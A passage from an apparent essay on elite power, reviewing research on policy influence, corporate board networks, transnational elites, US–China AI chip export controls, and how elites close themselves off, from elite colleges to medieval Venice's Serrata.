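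They also recorded which organised interests took sides. Their list included groups that *Fortune* magazine had ranked as powerful, together with ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. For each issue they calculated a score:

net alignment = ln(1 + groups in favour) − ln(1 + groups against)

A group that only somewhat favoured or opposed the change counted as half a group. The logarithm makes the step from one group to two count for more than the step from ten to eleven.

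The table gives the estimated effect of each influence on whether a change passed. Gilens and Page scaled all three influences from 0 to 1 so that readers can compare their effects.

| | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens' preferences | .64 | .03 |
| Economic elites' preferences | .81 | .76 |
| Interest-group alignment | .59 | .56 |

Average citizens, affluent people and interest groups each seem to matter when considered alone, which helps to explain why every school of thought has found support. But when all three are considered together, the effect of average citizens almost vanishes. A change that one in five affluent people supported had about an 18 per cent chance of adoption, compared with about 45 per cent for a change that four in five supported. The chance was 16 per cent when five interest groups were strongly against a change and none were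 in favour, and it rose to 47 per cent when the groups were strongly in favour. When only average citizens changed their minds, the chance stayed near 30 per cent. This counts against the pluralist idea that officials anticipate what voters want, because policy would then follow voters' wishes even if nobody voiced them.

Gilens and Page acknowledge that their measures are imperfect. They use people at the ninetieth income percentile to represent the elite, but a household at that level had an income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, which made it comfortable but hardly part of a power elite. They defend this choice by citing a 2011 survey in which the views of the top 2 per cent correlated at .91 with those of the top tenth, but only at .69 with those of the average respondent. The three influences they measure together explain only about 7 per cent of the variation in policy outcomes.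 Gilens and Page think better data on the very rich might raise this figure, but they accept that much of policy may be idiosyncratic or depend on factors outside all the theories they test.

### When the rich and the middle class agree

The most serious criticism concerns how often average citizens and economic elites want the same things. Their preferences correlate at .78 in the paper's own data, so the model can tell their influence apart only from the cases in which they differ. Bashir (2015) argued that in these conditions the model is likely to understate the influence of people in the middle. The political scientists J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien sorted the same cases by what the majority of each group wanted and found that the two majorities agreed about nine times out of ten. On the 185 issues where they disagreed, the affluent got the outcome they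 wanted 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent.

Gilens and Page anticipated part of this in 2014. They accepted that average citizens often get what they want, but said this happens because those citizens agree with people who have real influence. They called the result "democracy by coincidence". They added that the two groups disagree on important matters, including taxes, trade, corporate regulation and abortion. The truly rich probably differ from the middle class more than the merely affluent do, so small gaps in the data may understate the real ones.

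Their answer supports the claim about influence better than the claim about winning. Gilens and Page also wrote that a majority generally loses when it disagrees with economic elites, and a split of 53 to 47 does not support this. But sorting by majorities discards information, because it treats a gap between 49 and 51 per cent support the same as one between 30 and 70. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the contrast in the table. Within the usual margin of error, the effect of average citizens is at most about .19, a quarter of the elites' figure, although that margin is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it.

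Gilens and Page also found that the positions of business groups had almost no correlation with the preferences of affluent individuals (−.02), which matters more to whether a single elite rules than the dispute over the middle class does. This surprised them. They suggest that affluent people tend to want less government spending on nearly everything, whereas drug companies, defence contractors and farm groups lobby for spending that benefits them. So the study found two sources of influence with almost unrelated aims. That fits a country in which several wealthy interests have strong influence, and it gives no support to the idea of one group that agrees on the large decisions.

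Business groups had more influence than groups with a mass membership, mainly because there were more of them. Their combined effect was .43, compared with .24 for membership groups, but roughly twice as many business groups took part in the average dispute, so one business group had about as much influence as one membership group. Gilens and Page therefore found most support for theories of economic-elite domination and for "biased pluralism", in which many groups compete but most of them represent business.

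Mills could have objected that the study covers only policies that pollsters chose to ask about, because he placed the elite's power in decisions that the public heard of afterwards. A poll-based study could never have included the decision to build the atomic bomb, for example. The study also measures income, whereas Mills defined the elite by the posts its members held. Gilens and Page acknowledge that they can say nothing directly about officials or party activists who are powerful but not rich.

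### The disappearance of the inner circle

If business leaders do act together, they need some way to meet and form common views, and company boards provided it for most of the twentieth century. A person who sits on the boards of two companies creates a link called an interlock. Researchers often use such people to represent the corporate elite because, according to *Is the corporate elite disintegrating?* (2016), directors with several seats can carry their beliefs between boardrooms and into civic life. The sociologist Michael Useem called the best connected of them the "inner circle".

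Chu and Davis (2016) found in *Who Killed the Inner Circle?* that this circle had largely disappeared. They followed more than 27,000 directors of large American companies from 1997 to 2010. Seventeen people sat on six or more boards of S&P 1500 companies, a list of large and medium-sized firms, in 2000, and the lawyer Vernon Jordan sat on nine. In 2010 nobody sat on more than five. The average company had direct ties to 7.14 others in 2000 and to 4.98 in 2010.

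A few people can greatly affect such a network, because a director with *k* seats creates *k*(*k* − 1)/2 ties between companies, which is one tie for two seats and 45 for ten. When the best-connected directors retired, the whole network became looser. In 2000 the most central of the S&P 500 companies, Sara Lee, could reach 84 per cent of the connected firms in three steps, similar to the shares earlier researchers had found at various dates since 1904. By 2010 the most central company could reach only 61 per cent.

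Chu and Davis attribute the change to the way boards chose new directors. In 1997 someone with three or more seats was 2.2 times as likely to gain another as someone with one seat. By 2009 such a person was only 0.66 times as likely. The preference reversed abruptly between 2002 and 2003, after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, as investors came to see holding several seats as a sign of overwork rather than talent. From 2004 an influential firm that advises shareholders recommended withholding votes from anyone with more than six seats. Fewer than ten people were over that limit, so the rule itself can't have done much, but boards had clearly become less willing to appoint people who already held several seats.

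To check this explanation, Chu and Davis simulated the appointments of those years twice. With the observed preferences, the average distance between companies in the simulated 2010 network was about five steps, almost the same as in the real one. When they kept the preferences of 1997–2002, the distance stayed close to four, as it had been in the 1990s. They also ruled out several other causes, such as smaller boards or an influx of new internet companies. In a University of Pennsylvania thesis, Singh (2023) applied their methods to later years and found further strong declines after 2010, along with better connections for female and non-American directors.

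The political consequences are less certain than the decline itself. In data from 1980, executives who shared a board differed by 24 percentage points in the share of their donations that went to Republicans, compared with 34 points for executives in general. Chu and Davis simulated this effect in their own networks. The simulated gap between board colleagues rose from 24 points in the 1997 network to 30 in the 2010 network, and more executives gave almost everything to one party. Chu and Davis assumed that every board tie had the same effect in both years, and they chose some settings by trial and error to match the older findings. The results therefore show how a thinner network would affect donations if ties still worked as they did in 1980.

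Figures in the same paper also give some reason not to equate busy directors with a united elite. Among the largest firms in earlier studies, the number of people with six or more seats fell from 27 in 1912 to three in 1935 and none in 1974. The samples differ between periods, but the network remained well connected at all three dates. Business leaders also organised vigorously against unions and regulation in the 1930s and the 1970s, even though few directors held many seats.

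### Cohesion and power

The sociologist Mark Mizruchi had already argued in 2013 that the American corporate elite had fractured. In his account, as Chu and Davis summarise it, a moderate and well-connected group of business leaders took an interest in the health of the whole corporate system from early in the twentieth century. An active government, strong unions and banks with stakes in every industry forced them to unite. All three pressures weakened in the 1980s, and in Mizruchi's view the group had disappeared by the 1990s. Business had defeated organised labour, but chief executives now answered to impatient shareholders and had to fight for their own jobs. They had neither the motive nor the means to defend their common interests.

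Mizruchi argues that individual businesses became stronger while business as a collective became so weak that it could not agree on an agenda even in its own interest. Chu wrote in a summary for the London School of Economics that powerful people without such ties can pull society in many different directions. He linked the end of the old network to big business's inability to stop Donald Trump's rise. On this view, a divided elite can no longer steer society, but its members can still get favours and block threats.

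Blocking a policy change in the United States requires little unity. Gilens and Page found that, on proposals that drew any interest groups, most of the groups involved opposed change 55 per cent of the time and favoured it only 36 per cent of the time. Even when both the affluent and the interest groups strongly supported a change, it passed only 56 per cent of the time. An industry that opposes a new tax can try to stop the bill at any of many points, but one that wants to redesign the health system needs the support of many others, so the loss of the inner circle hinders it much more.

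Domhoff would add that boards were never the only place where executives met. They also discuss general policy in the policy-planning groups he describes, which a director can join without holding six company seats. This is a reasonable objection to inferring a weaker elite from fewer interlocks alone. Chu and Davis reply in a footnote that other researchers have found declines in other sources of elite cohesion. The disagreement can't be settled with the survey data on influence, which end in 2002, when the network had only begun to loosen. We therefore can't tell from them whether the rich had less effect on policy once their boards shared fewer directors.

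Power may also have moved to people who do not need a board network. The number of listed American companies fell by more than half between 1997 and 2012, and some of the firms that did go public gave their founders extra votes. Chu and Davis mention that Mark Zuckerberg controlled a majority of the votes at Facebook, and they suggest that the people who direct public corporations may no longer be society's elite. An owner with that much control can commit an enormous company without persuading the other directors. A few such owners could have more power than the old inner circle while agreeing on very little.

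It is therefore doubtful that a small group acts together often enough to rule. There is good evidence that wealth and business organisation influence American policy more than ordinary opinion does, though the size of the gap is disputed. There is much less evidence of joint rule, and the trend on company boards since 2000 has been away from it. In Mizruchi's history, business leaders once stood together because unions and the government could hurt them. If AI freed an elite from other people, so that nobody below could hurt it, its members might lose their best reason to cooperate.

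## Transnational elites

An international elite could exist even though the American inner circle has declined. As companies spread production and finance across borders in the 1980s and 1990s, some sociologists argued that the people at the top were leaving national elites and forming one that spanned the world economy. If they are right, studying one country's boards and laws would miss this elite.

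### Who belongs

The sociologist Leslie Sklair, in *The Transnational Capitalist Class and the Discourse of Globalization*, divides a transnational capitalist class into four fractions:

- the people who own and control transnational corporations and their local affiliates
- globalizing bureaucrats and politicians
- globalizing professionals
- consumerist elites, by which he means merchants and the media

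He says members share five traits. Their economic interests link them to the whole world rather than to one country. They seek control over the workplace, politics and everyday culture. They look outward on most questions. They lead similar lives, with the same kinds of universities, clubs, resorts and guarded housing. They also present themselves as citizens of the world as well as of their birthplace. One of his examples is Percy Barnevik, the Swede who built the engineering group Asea Brown Boveri and had a reputation for living in his corporate jet.

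A minister who has never owned a share can therefore belong to the transnational elite. Sklair points to Latin American politicians such as Fernando Henrique Cardoso of Brazil, who favoured freer markets and presented them at home as sound national policy. Such politicians justify subsidies to foreign firms by saying that the country must compete. Sklair uses these cases to reject the idea that globalization is a Western plot.

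For *The transnational capitalist class*, Sklair (2001) interviewed executives and managers from more than eighty of the world's 500 largest corporations. Interviews like these are good evidence of how executives see themselves, but weaker evidence that they act together. In *Democracy and the transnational capitalist class*, Sklair (2002) nevertheless claims that this class increasingly holds effective power in the global system, though he grants that its fractions are not united on every issue. He counts officials and professionals as members, so his group is closer to Mills's power elite than to a class of owners who govern.

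William Robinson made a stronger claim in 2004. According to *Where is the global corporate elite?* (Heemskerk, Takes and colleagues, 2016), he expected the process that had formed national capitalist classes to repeat itself on a world scale. In his theory, the members of this global class are those who own or control transnational capital. He also thought the class was acquiring its own state. This state would be a loose apparatus of bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization, and the parts of national governments that carry out their policies, rather than a world government. That would make the owners a ruling class in the strict sense. Robinson's theory is also easier to test than Sklair's, since it implies that governments will increasingly side with transnational owners when national and transnational interests conflict.

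In *Superclass* (2008), David Rothkopf estimated that the transnational elite had about 6,000 members, counting anyone who could regularly influence the lives of millions of people in several countries. His group includes presidents, executives, generals, religious leaders and the heads of terrorist organisations. Six thousand was about one in a million of the world's population at the time, which suggests a convenient cut-off rather than a natural boundary. It is also hard to see what decisions religious leaders and the heads of terrorist organisations would make together.

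In *Giants* (2018), Peter Phillips instead identified the elite by the positions people held. He listed the 199 directors of the 17 investment firms that each managed more than a trillion dollars, then added members of policy groups such as the Trilateral Commission, for a total of 389 people. Anyone can check who belongs to a group defined this way. But his list matters only if the directors control the companies in which their firms hold shares.

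### The network of corporate control

Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, tried to measure that control. They took 43,060 transnational corporations from a 2007 database, defined as companies that hold at least 10 per cent of the shares of firms in more than one country. They then traced all the recorded owners above these corporations and all the firms below them, which produced a network of 600,508 companies and people with about a million ownership ties.

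Databases record ownership but not control, so Vitali and colleagues had to estimate it. Under their main rule, a shareholder with more than half the shares has full control and the others have none. Control also adds up along chains of ownership:

control of *i* = Σ C(*i*, *j*) × (revenue of *j* + control of *j*)

The sum runs over every firm *j* in which *i* holds shares, and C(*i*, *j*) is the fraction of *j* that *i* controls. Suppose A owns 60 per cent of B, and B owns 55 per cent of C. A has a claim to only 33 per cent of C's profits, but under the rule A is assigned the whole revenue of both companies. Where firms own one another in a circle, the formula would count the same revenue repeatedly, so Vitali and colleagues wrote an algorithm to correct this.

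"The Network of Global Corporate Control" found that 737 shareholders had 80 per cent of the control over the revenue of all transnational corporations. About 1,300 companies formed the core of the ownership network and owned shares in one another, directly or through other companies. Within this core, 147 corporations held nearly 40 per cent of all control. Three-quarters of the companies in the core were financial companies.

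Critics object that asset managers' holdings inflate these figures. An asset manager invests other people's savings, often through index funds that buy small stakes in every company on a list. It may hold 5 per cent of each of thousands of firms without being able to dictate to any of them. Adding up these stakes makes it appear to control 5 per cent of the economy.

The majority rule, taken literally, gives a 5 per cent holder no control. The objection is stronger against the two other models that Vitali and colleagues used to check their results. One treats a 5 per cent stake as 5 per cent of control, and the other gives extra weight to whoever has the largest stake. If one manager holds 6 per cent of a company, ten others hold 1 per cent each and the rest of the shares are too scattered to count, this last model gives the 6 per cent holder 78 per cent of the control.

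Vitali and colleagues report the same overall pattern under all three models, but none of the models tests whether a shareholder has ever changed a company's decision. They acknowledge the theory that financial firms do not buy shares to control companies, cite evidence against it, and reply that the top holders could at least exert control through votes or private talks. They also say no study had shown or ruled out that the core had ever acted as a bloc. Their result is therefore evidence of a capacity for joint control, but supporting Phillips's list would take evidence that somebody uses that capacity.

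The study also counts companies rather than the people who would make up an elite. Firms in the core own about three-quarters of one another's shares, so a search for a firm's final owner can lead back to the same firm. The executives of these firms may answer to hardly anyone outside the core, or they may answer to savers and regulators who do not appear in the ownership data. *Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI* (2026) narrows the problem by tracing the chains of intermediaries behind particular companies, such as the Italian energy firm Enel.

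### Directors who cross borders

Directors who sit on boards in several countries are better evidence of an elite, because they are people who meet. William Carroll's *Transnationalists and national networkers in the global corporate elite* (2009) followed the directors of the world's 500 largest corporations from 1996 to 2006 and looked for an inner circle of cosmopolitans. *The global corporate elite after the financial crisis* (Heemskerk, Fennema and Carroll, 2016) reports that his research had found by 2007 that the transnational group made up 29 per cent of the directors who sat on more than one of these boards. The group connected national networks rather than forming a separate one, and most of its members were active mainly in one country.

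The 2016 study covers a longer period. It compares the boards of 176 very large firms (135 industrial companies and 41 banks) at four dates.

| Interlocks | 1976 | 1996 | 2006 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within countries | 459 | 377 | 216 | 177 |
| Between countries | 100 | 95 | 106 | 79 |
| Share between countries | 18% | 20% | 33% | 31% |

Heemskerk, Fennema and Carroll interpret these figures as a shift of the corporate elite from a national to a transnational orientation. The number of cross-border ties fell by a fifth, but their share rose because national ties disappeared faster. Directors had not built a world network to replace the national ones, and by 2013 the whole network had less than half as many ties as in 1976.

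The cross-border ties proved durable, however. In 2001 the sociologist Fred Block argued against Robinson that in a global depression each national group would protect itself and forget its commitments to the others. The financial crisis of 2008 came close to testing this. Among the 135 firms sampled both before and after the crisis, ties within countries fell from 157 to 127, while ties between countries fell only from 71 to 67. Block's prediction failed, at least for company boards. But a firm gives up little by keeping a director, and the crisis did not set the largest governments against one another. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, whose explanation the study tests, gives part of the credit for this to an American government that could still persuade China to let its currency rise.

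The network was also far from global. In 2013, 91 per cent of the cross-border ties were within Europe or between Europe and the United States, partly because only five of the 176 firms in the sample came from outside Europe, North America, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. The numbers are small enough that a few companies can change them substantially. Three British firms accounted for 22 of Britain's 38 cross-border ties in 2006, and one of them, AstraZeneca, had lost nine of its ten ties by 2013.

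In *Where is the global corporate elite?*, Heemskerk and colleagues avoided the problem of a small sample by using 5.2 million firms with 37 million interlocks. They used an algorithm to sort the firms' cities into groups with many ties inside and few outside. The resulting 14 communities contained 92 per cent of the interlocks between cities, but the algorithm draws groups to keep ties inside them, so this figure is less decisive than it sounds. Which cities were grouped together is more informative, because the algorithm had no data on nationality. Russian cities formed their own community, Czech and Slovak cities were grouped together, and Portuguese cities were grouped with Brazilian rather than Spanish ones. London was the best-connected city in the world, while Chinese, Japanese and Russian cities had few ties beyond their own communities.

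Most of those 5.2 million firms are small, and the American records are poor, so the map may misplace the people at the very top. But Heemskerk and Takes, in *The Corporate Elite Community Structure of Global Capitalism*, also found regional clusters among the million largest firms, with strong ties across the Atlantic. Carroll and his co-authors concluded in 2010 that a transnational capitalist class was "in the making, but not (yet) made", and the later evidence gives little reason to disagree.

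### What remains national

Sceptics reply that elites remain national in the things that matter most to them. This is best documented for careers, where most directors in Carroll's study sat on boards in only one country. Much less is known about whom elites marry or to whom they pass their position. Sklair's evidence on resorts and business schools shows only how rich people spend their money, and studies of company boards don't collect facts about marriage or succession. Nobody has therefore shown that this elite is a social class in Mills's sense.

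A harder problem for Robinson is that transnational elites still depend on states for law and protection. Shares and patents have value because states enforce the rights attached to them, and corporations rely on national armies and police to defend their mines, ships and data centres. Robinson expected international bodies to take over part of this role. But the World Trade Organization's appeals body could no longer hear cases after December 2019, because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

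Governments have also acted against transnational business directly. From 2018 the United States put tariffs on hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Chinese goods, many of which American companies had ordered. In March 2022 Britain froze the assets of the Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich over his ties to Vladimir Putin. Abramovich owned property in several countries and also had Israeli and Portuguese citizenship, but he needed a British government licence to sell his London football club.

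Robinson could answer that he always expected a struggle between nationally minded and transnational capitalists, and that he called the outcome far from settled. That reply is fair for any single case, but it becomes less convincing as the cases accumulate, because under his theory the transnational side should be gaining.

### The trade in AI chips

The AI industry is a hard test for both views because it depends heavily on other countries. Nvidia designs its chips in California, and a Taiwanese company makes them with Dutch machines. Foreign investors help pay for the data centres. SoftBank of Japan and MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi, were among the first backers of Stargate, the American data-centre project that OpenAI announced in January 2025. Owners with interests like these have strong reasons to want open borders. But governments also see advanced chips as a military matter,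 so even if business fails to keep borders open for AI, it might still succeed for cars or shipping.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes how the Trump administration halted exports in April 2025 and three months later let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed to stay within American limits. In December it agreed to sales of the more powerful H200, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) lists the conditions that followed in January 2026, including that shipments to China not exceed half of those to American customers and that the chips pass tests in the United States.

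In November 2026, a congressional committee released documents on chip exports to China. According to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, the documents show that Nvidia and its rival AMD asked to export 3.4 million chips and received permission for nearly 880,000. The approvals covered 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba wanted and all 150,000 that Tencent wanted, although Tencent had been on a Pentagon list of companies with links to China's military since January 2025.

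American approval was not enough. In July, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported an American official's statement that only a very small quantity of the chips had arrived. China also licensed the imports case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), and it wanted its companies to use Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Beijing could still block sales that the buyers and sellers wanted and Washington had approved.

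In November the United States tightened its own controls. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Days later the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, which had let Chinese companies rent chips in other countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers any customer whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China or another listed country.

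The same rule requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for qualifying buyers with an American parent company. Two companies with data centres in the same Malaysian city may therefore face different rules because their parent companies are based in different countries. If Sklair is right, a parent company's home country should matter less over time.

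Business still influenced these decisions. Huang's lobbying preceded the opening of December 2025, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that the head of export controls had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Nvidia also had less at stake than it seems. Licensed sales to China brought in $2.4 billion in the three months to October 2026, about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue, and the company might have fought harder if it had stood to lose half its income. In November it stopped these shipments without explaining why.

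Even so, Nvidia's influence worked through Washington and did not extend to Beijing. A corporate chief who lobbies a president while the Pentagon keeps a list of suspect customers fits Mills's account of the United States better than Sklair's or Robinson's account of the world. On this evidence, if AI concentrates power, it is more likely to strengthen separate elites in Washington and Beijing than to create a single elite above both. Rivalry between them could keep each one united, as Mills thought the military threat did in the 1950s, even if unions and voters could no longer hurt business leaders.

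## How elites keep outsiders out

An elite can be united and still be open to anyone with enough talent or luck. Most of the evidence on whether such elites control who joins them is much older than AI.

### Exclusion and usurpation

Max Weber described closure in *Economy and Society*, published shortly after his death in 1920. He argued that as more people compete for a livelihood, some of them gain an interest in limiting the competition. They use a trait of other competitors, such as their language, religion or descent, as a reason to shut them out. Weber thought it hardly mattered which trait they picked. If they succeed, they usually seek a law or an organisation to enforce the limit, which turns their advantage into a legal monopoly. He added that a group stays open as long as its members expect to benefit from newcomers.

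In 1979 the British sociologist Frank Parkin divided closure into two forms: exclusion, in which a group protects its advantages by keeping out those below it, and usurpation, in which excluded people act together to take a share of what the group above them has. The law usually supports exclusion, while usurpation relies on strikes, marches and boycotts. Some groups do both, such as a union of white craftsmen that strikes against its employer and also refuses to admit Black workers. Parkin thought the two main means of exclusion in modern capitalist societies were property and educational credentials.

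### Privilege, property and schooling

The plainest way to exclude people is by law. In 1781 a French royal ordinance reserved most direct commissions in the army for men who could prove four generations of nobility. Rules like this close a group firmly, but everyone can see them and a new government can repeal them. The French revolutionaries opened public offices to all citizens in 1789.

Inheritance can keep outsiders out of power without any rule about who may hold office. Many English landed families left the whole estate to the eldest son and used legal settlements that stopped him from selling it. He then had the income and local influence to enter Parliament, which was formally open to other men of property. Wealth passed down this way is harder to attack than a legal privilege, because attacking it looks like attacking property in general.

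The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that schools make inherited advantages look earned. He used the term "cultural capital" for the knowledge, tastes and ways of speaking that families pass on and schools reward. A child of educated parents arrives at school at ease with the language and books that teachers value. Teachers mistake this ease for talent and give the child better marks, which lead to a diploma that employers treat as proof of ability. People who fail to get a diploma often accept that they deserved to fail. In *The State Nobility* (1989), Bourdieu applied this argument to the *grandes écoles*, the selective colleges that train many of France's senior officials and executives.

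Bourdieu's argument is hard to test because children with cultured parents also tend to have more money and higher test scores. Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, partly avoided this problem by comparing applicants with similar scores. They linked admissions records from several American colleges to income tax records and to results on the SAT and ACT, the standard entrance tests. They focused on twelve "Ivy-Plus" colleges: the eight in the Ivy League, Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago. Fewer than one American in two hundred attends one, but Chetty and colleagues report that alumni include more than a tenth of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, a quarter of senators and three-quarters of the Supreme Court justices appointed in the previous half-century.

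Children from the richest 1 per cent of families were more than twice as likely to attend one of these colleges as middle-class children with comparable scores. Two-thirds of the gap arose because the colleges admitted rich applicants at higher rates, and the rest because rich children were more likely to apply and to accept a place if offered one. The leading state universities gave rich applicants no such advantage.

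Admission rates were higher because the colleges favoured the children of former students, recruited athletes, and gave rich applicants higher non-academic ratings, for things such as activities outside class. Deming highlights the preference for former students' children. Those from the top 1 per cent were five times as likely to get in as applicants with comparable credentials.

Chetty and colleagues estimated the effect of attending an elite college by studying applicants on waiting lists. A college may take someone from its list because it is short of, say, oboe players that year, so some of those it admits are no stronger than those it rejects. The researchers checked this by showing that applicants whom one college took from its list were no more likely to get into other colleges than those it rejected. By their estimates, attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average public flagship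 raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1 per cent of earners by half. It nearly doubled the chance of attending an elite graduate school and almost tripled the chance of working at a prestigious firm. The effect on average earnings was much smaller, so these colleges mainly affect who reaches the very top.

Chetty and colleagues also found that test scores predicted success after college, but none of the three factors that helped rich applicants predicted greater success, and some predicted less. This is strong evidence against the defence that colleges prefer rich applicants because colleges see promise that tests miss. The findings don't show that a closed group runs the country, since almost nine in ten of those chief executives went elsewhere. The study probably understates the advantage of birth, because money and educated parents also raise test scores.

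Employers can also keep outsiders out through hiring. The sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people who hired for leading American law firms, investment banks and consultancies, and worked in one firm's recruiting department. More than half of her interviewees said that cultural fit was what mattered most in a job interview, by which they meant similarity to the firm's existing staff in background, hobbies and manner. They wanted colleagues whose company they would enjoy on long working days, and were often unaware that this favoured people who had rowed or played squash.

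In a 2016 experiment, Rivera and András Tilcsik sent invented applications to 316 offices of top law firms. The invented students had identical grades, but some listed sailing, polo and classical music, while others listed athletics, country music and an award for students on financial aid. The upper-class man was invited to interview by 16 per cent of the offices that got his application, and the lower-class man by 1 per cent. Upper-class women did slightly worse than lower-class women, at 4 and 6 per cent. Lawyers they interviewed suspected that a rich woman would be less committed to the job. The firms sent only 22 invitations, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between the men is too wide to be due to chance.

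These firms can exclude outsiders without anyone intending to. The partners choose people they like, and those people later choose others in the same way, so reformers can't end the exclusion by repealing a law.

### The closing of Venice's Great Council

In medieval Venice, a group that rose through open competition later put an end to it. Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, attribute this change to the wealth merchants made from long-distance trade. In the tenth century the city's ruler, the doge, often came from the same family as earlier doges. As trade grew, newly rich merchants were able to limit his power. From 1032 a doge could no longer appoint his successor, and after a mob killed Doge Vitale Michiel II in 1172, leading families set up an elected parliament, the Great Council.

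A contract called the *colleganza* helped poorer men get rich. An investor who stayed in Venice put up the money, and a travelling merchant took the goods overseas, sold them and brought back others. The investor usually kept three-quarters of the profit, and the traveller, who needed no money of his own, kept a quarter. The investor bore any loss, but only up to the amount he had put in. Profits could exceed 100 per cent, so a traveller might become an investor after a few good voyages, and rich investors could expect a seat on the Council.

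Puga and Trefler tracked which families entered and left the Council between 1261 and 1296, using membership lists with 8,178 names. At the start, 162 families had seats, and 21 of them held half the seats. By the end, 47 of the 162 had lost all their seats, and 50 new families held 13 per cent of the Council. The Zane, a powerful old family, fell from ninth place to twenty-sixth, while the Caroso, who had no seats in the 1260s, rose to twenty-eighth.

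Venice's established families tried to keep newcomers off the Great Council. Four motions to restrict membership failed between 1286 and 1296, but the Council passed a fifth on 28 February 1297. Anyone who had sat on the Council in the previous four years could now return with the votes of only 12 members of the Council of Forty, which older families controlled. Other candidates faced much greater obstacles. In 1319 the Council abolished the election of new members, and from 1323 a man could sit only if his father and grandfather had done so. Venetians call this process the Serrata, or closure.

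Excluded people fought back. In 1300 a popular commoner named Boccono forced his way into the chamber with eleven associates, while armed supporters waited outside. Someone had overheard the plot, and the authorities executed the twelve men that night. A larger uprising failed in June 1310, partly because a storm cut communication between two groups of rebels. The historian Gerhard Rösch thinks the rebels had personal motives, but Puga and Trefler agree with those who see the revolts as resistance to the Serrata.

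The elite dealt with opposition both by using force and by giving opponents seats. Within a month of the uprising, it created the Council of Ten, which hunted down rebels and acquired its own police in 1319. As few as 20 families controlled the Council of Ten. Between 1297 and about 1310, the elite also let many of its most likely opponents into the Great Council, which grew from an average of 415 members to about 950. Of the 257 families in the Great Council in 1323, 107 had held no seats just before the Serrata, and 76 of those had held none in any surviving list going back to 1261.

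It seems odd that a council should more than double in size while it was closing. Puga and Trefler explain this with a model of when a revolt would succeed. Let *H* be the share of the population rich enough to sit on the Council, *M* the share of middling merchants who hope to join it, and *k* the advantage in fighting that members have because they control the state. If the Council becomes hereditary, the middling merchants lose their prospects. They can win a revolt only if

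*k* × *H* < *M*

The poor lose little when the Council closes, because they had no hope of a seat. Suppose that they make up 60 per cent of the population and that one Council member is worth three opponents in a fight. The Council can then close safely once its members reach 10 per cent of the population, because 3 × 10 equals the remaining 30. Closing trade is more dangerous, because it also harms the poor men who hoped to make money as travelling merchants. The Council members would then face everybody else and would have to be 25 per cent of the population, because 3 × 25 equals the remaining 75, so they had to recruit before they could close trade.

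The real nobility was a tiny fraction of a city of perhaps 100,000 people, so its advantage must have been far greater than three to one. Puga and Trefler also designed the model to reproduce a sequence of events they already knew, so its success proves little. The historian Frederic Lane put more weight on the Council's enlargement, which he thought calmed the rivalry between clans. His view is compatible with theirs up to 1310, but it doesn't explain why the Council then shut out everyone else or why nobles went on to restrict trade.

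In 1324 a new law stopped merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth, which kept poorer men out of large ventures. Between 1321 and 1329 the state also took over the galleys that carried silk, spices and bullion. It auctioned the right to run each voyage and allowed only nobles to bid. At least one commoner took part in 51 per cent of the surviving *colleganza* contracts from 1241–61, 27 per cent of those from 1310–23, and only one of the 34 from after 1323. No contracts survive from the years between 1262 and 1309, and different notaries, perhaps with different customers, wrote the surviving contracts in different periods. But even in the papers of one notary who worked both before and after 1324, the share of contracts with a commoner fell from 16 per cent to 3 per cent.

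Marriage then concentrated wealth within the nobility. A galley's cargo could be worth more than 150,000 ducats, too much for most families to finance alone, so rich families pooled their capital through marriage. In 1499 a daughter of Alvise Priuli married a son of the Pesaro family, and after he died she married his brother in 1502. In 1504 the two families controlled all three galleys on the route to Flanders. Puga and Trefler examined 6,959 noble marriages from 1400 to 1599 and found that the families at the centre of the marriage network were nearly all among those with the most seats before 1297. No family that first entered during the enlargement became important in the network.

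Newcomers had therefore gained a title and a vote but little of the money. By the late fourteenth century many nobles were poor, and they used their votes to demand state jobs. In 1367 they won the Great Council the right to approve all candidates, despite opposition from the richest families. The poorer nobles also pressed for stricter proof of noble birth, since rich nobles had been giving jobs to illegitimate sons and other relatives outside the nobility. In Parkin's terms, they practised usurpation against richer nobles and exclusion against commoners.

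The Serrata kept outsiders out of the Council for a long time. Before it, about 1.2 per cent of families left the Council each year, compared with 0.14 per cent between 1323 and 1500. But by the second half of the seventeenth century, the nobility had shrunk and could not pay for its war over Crete, according to *Power or exclusive noble rights* (Raines, 1991). The nobles rejected a proposal to officially sell admission because they feared for their reputation, but they admitted 125 families anyway as a reward for services to the state.

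### Families after an upheaval

In Venice, the same families stayed rich under rules they had written. Other families have kept some of their advantage after the rules changed or they lost most of their property.

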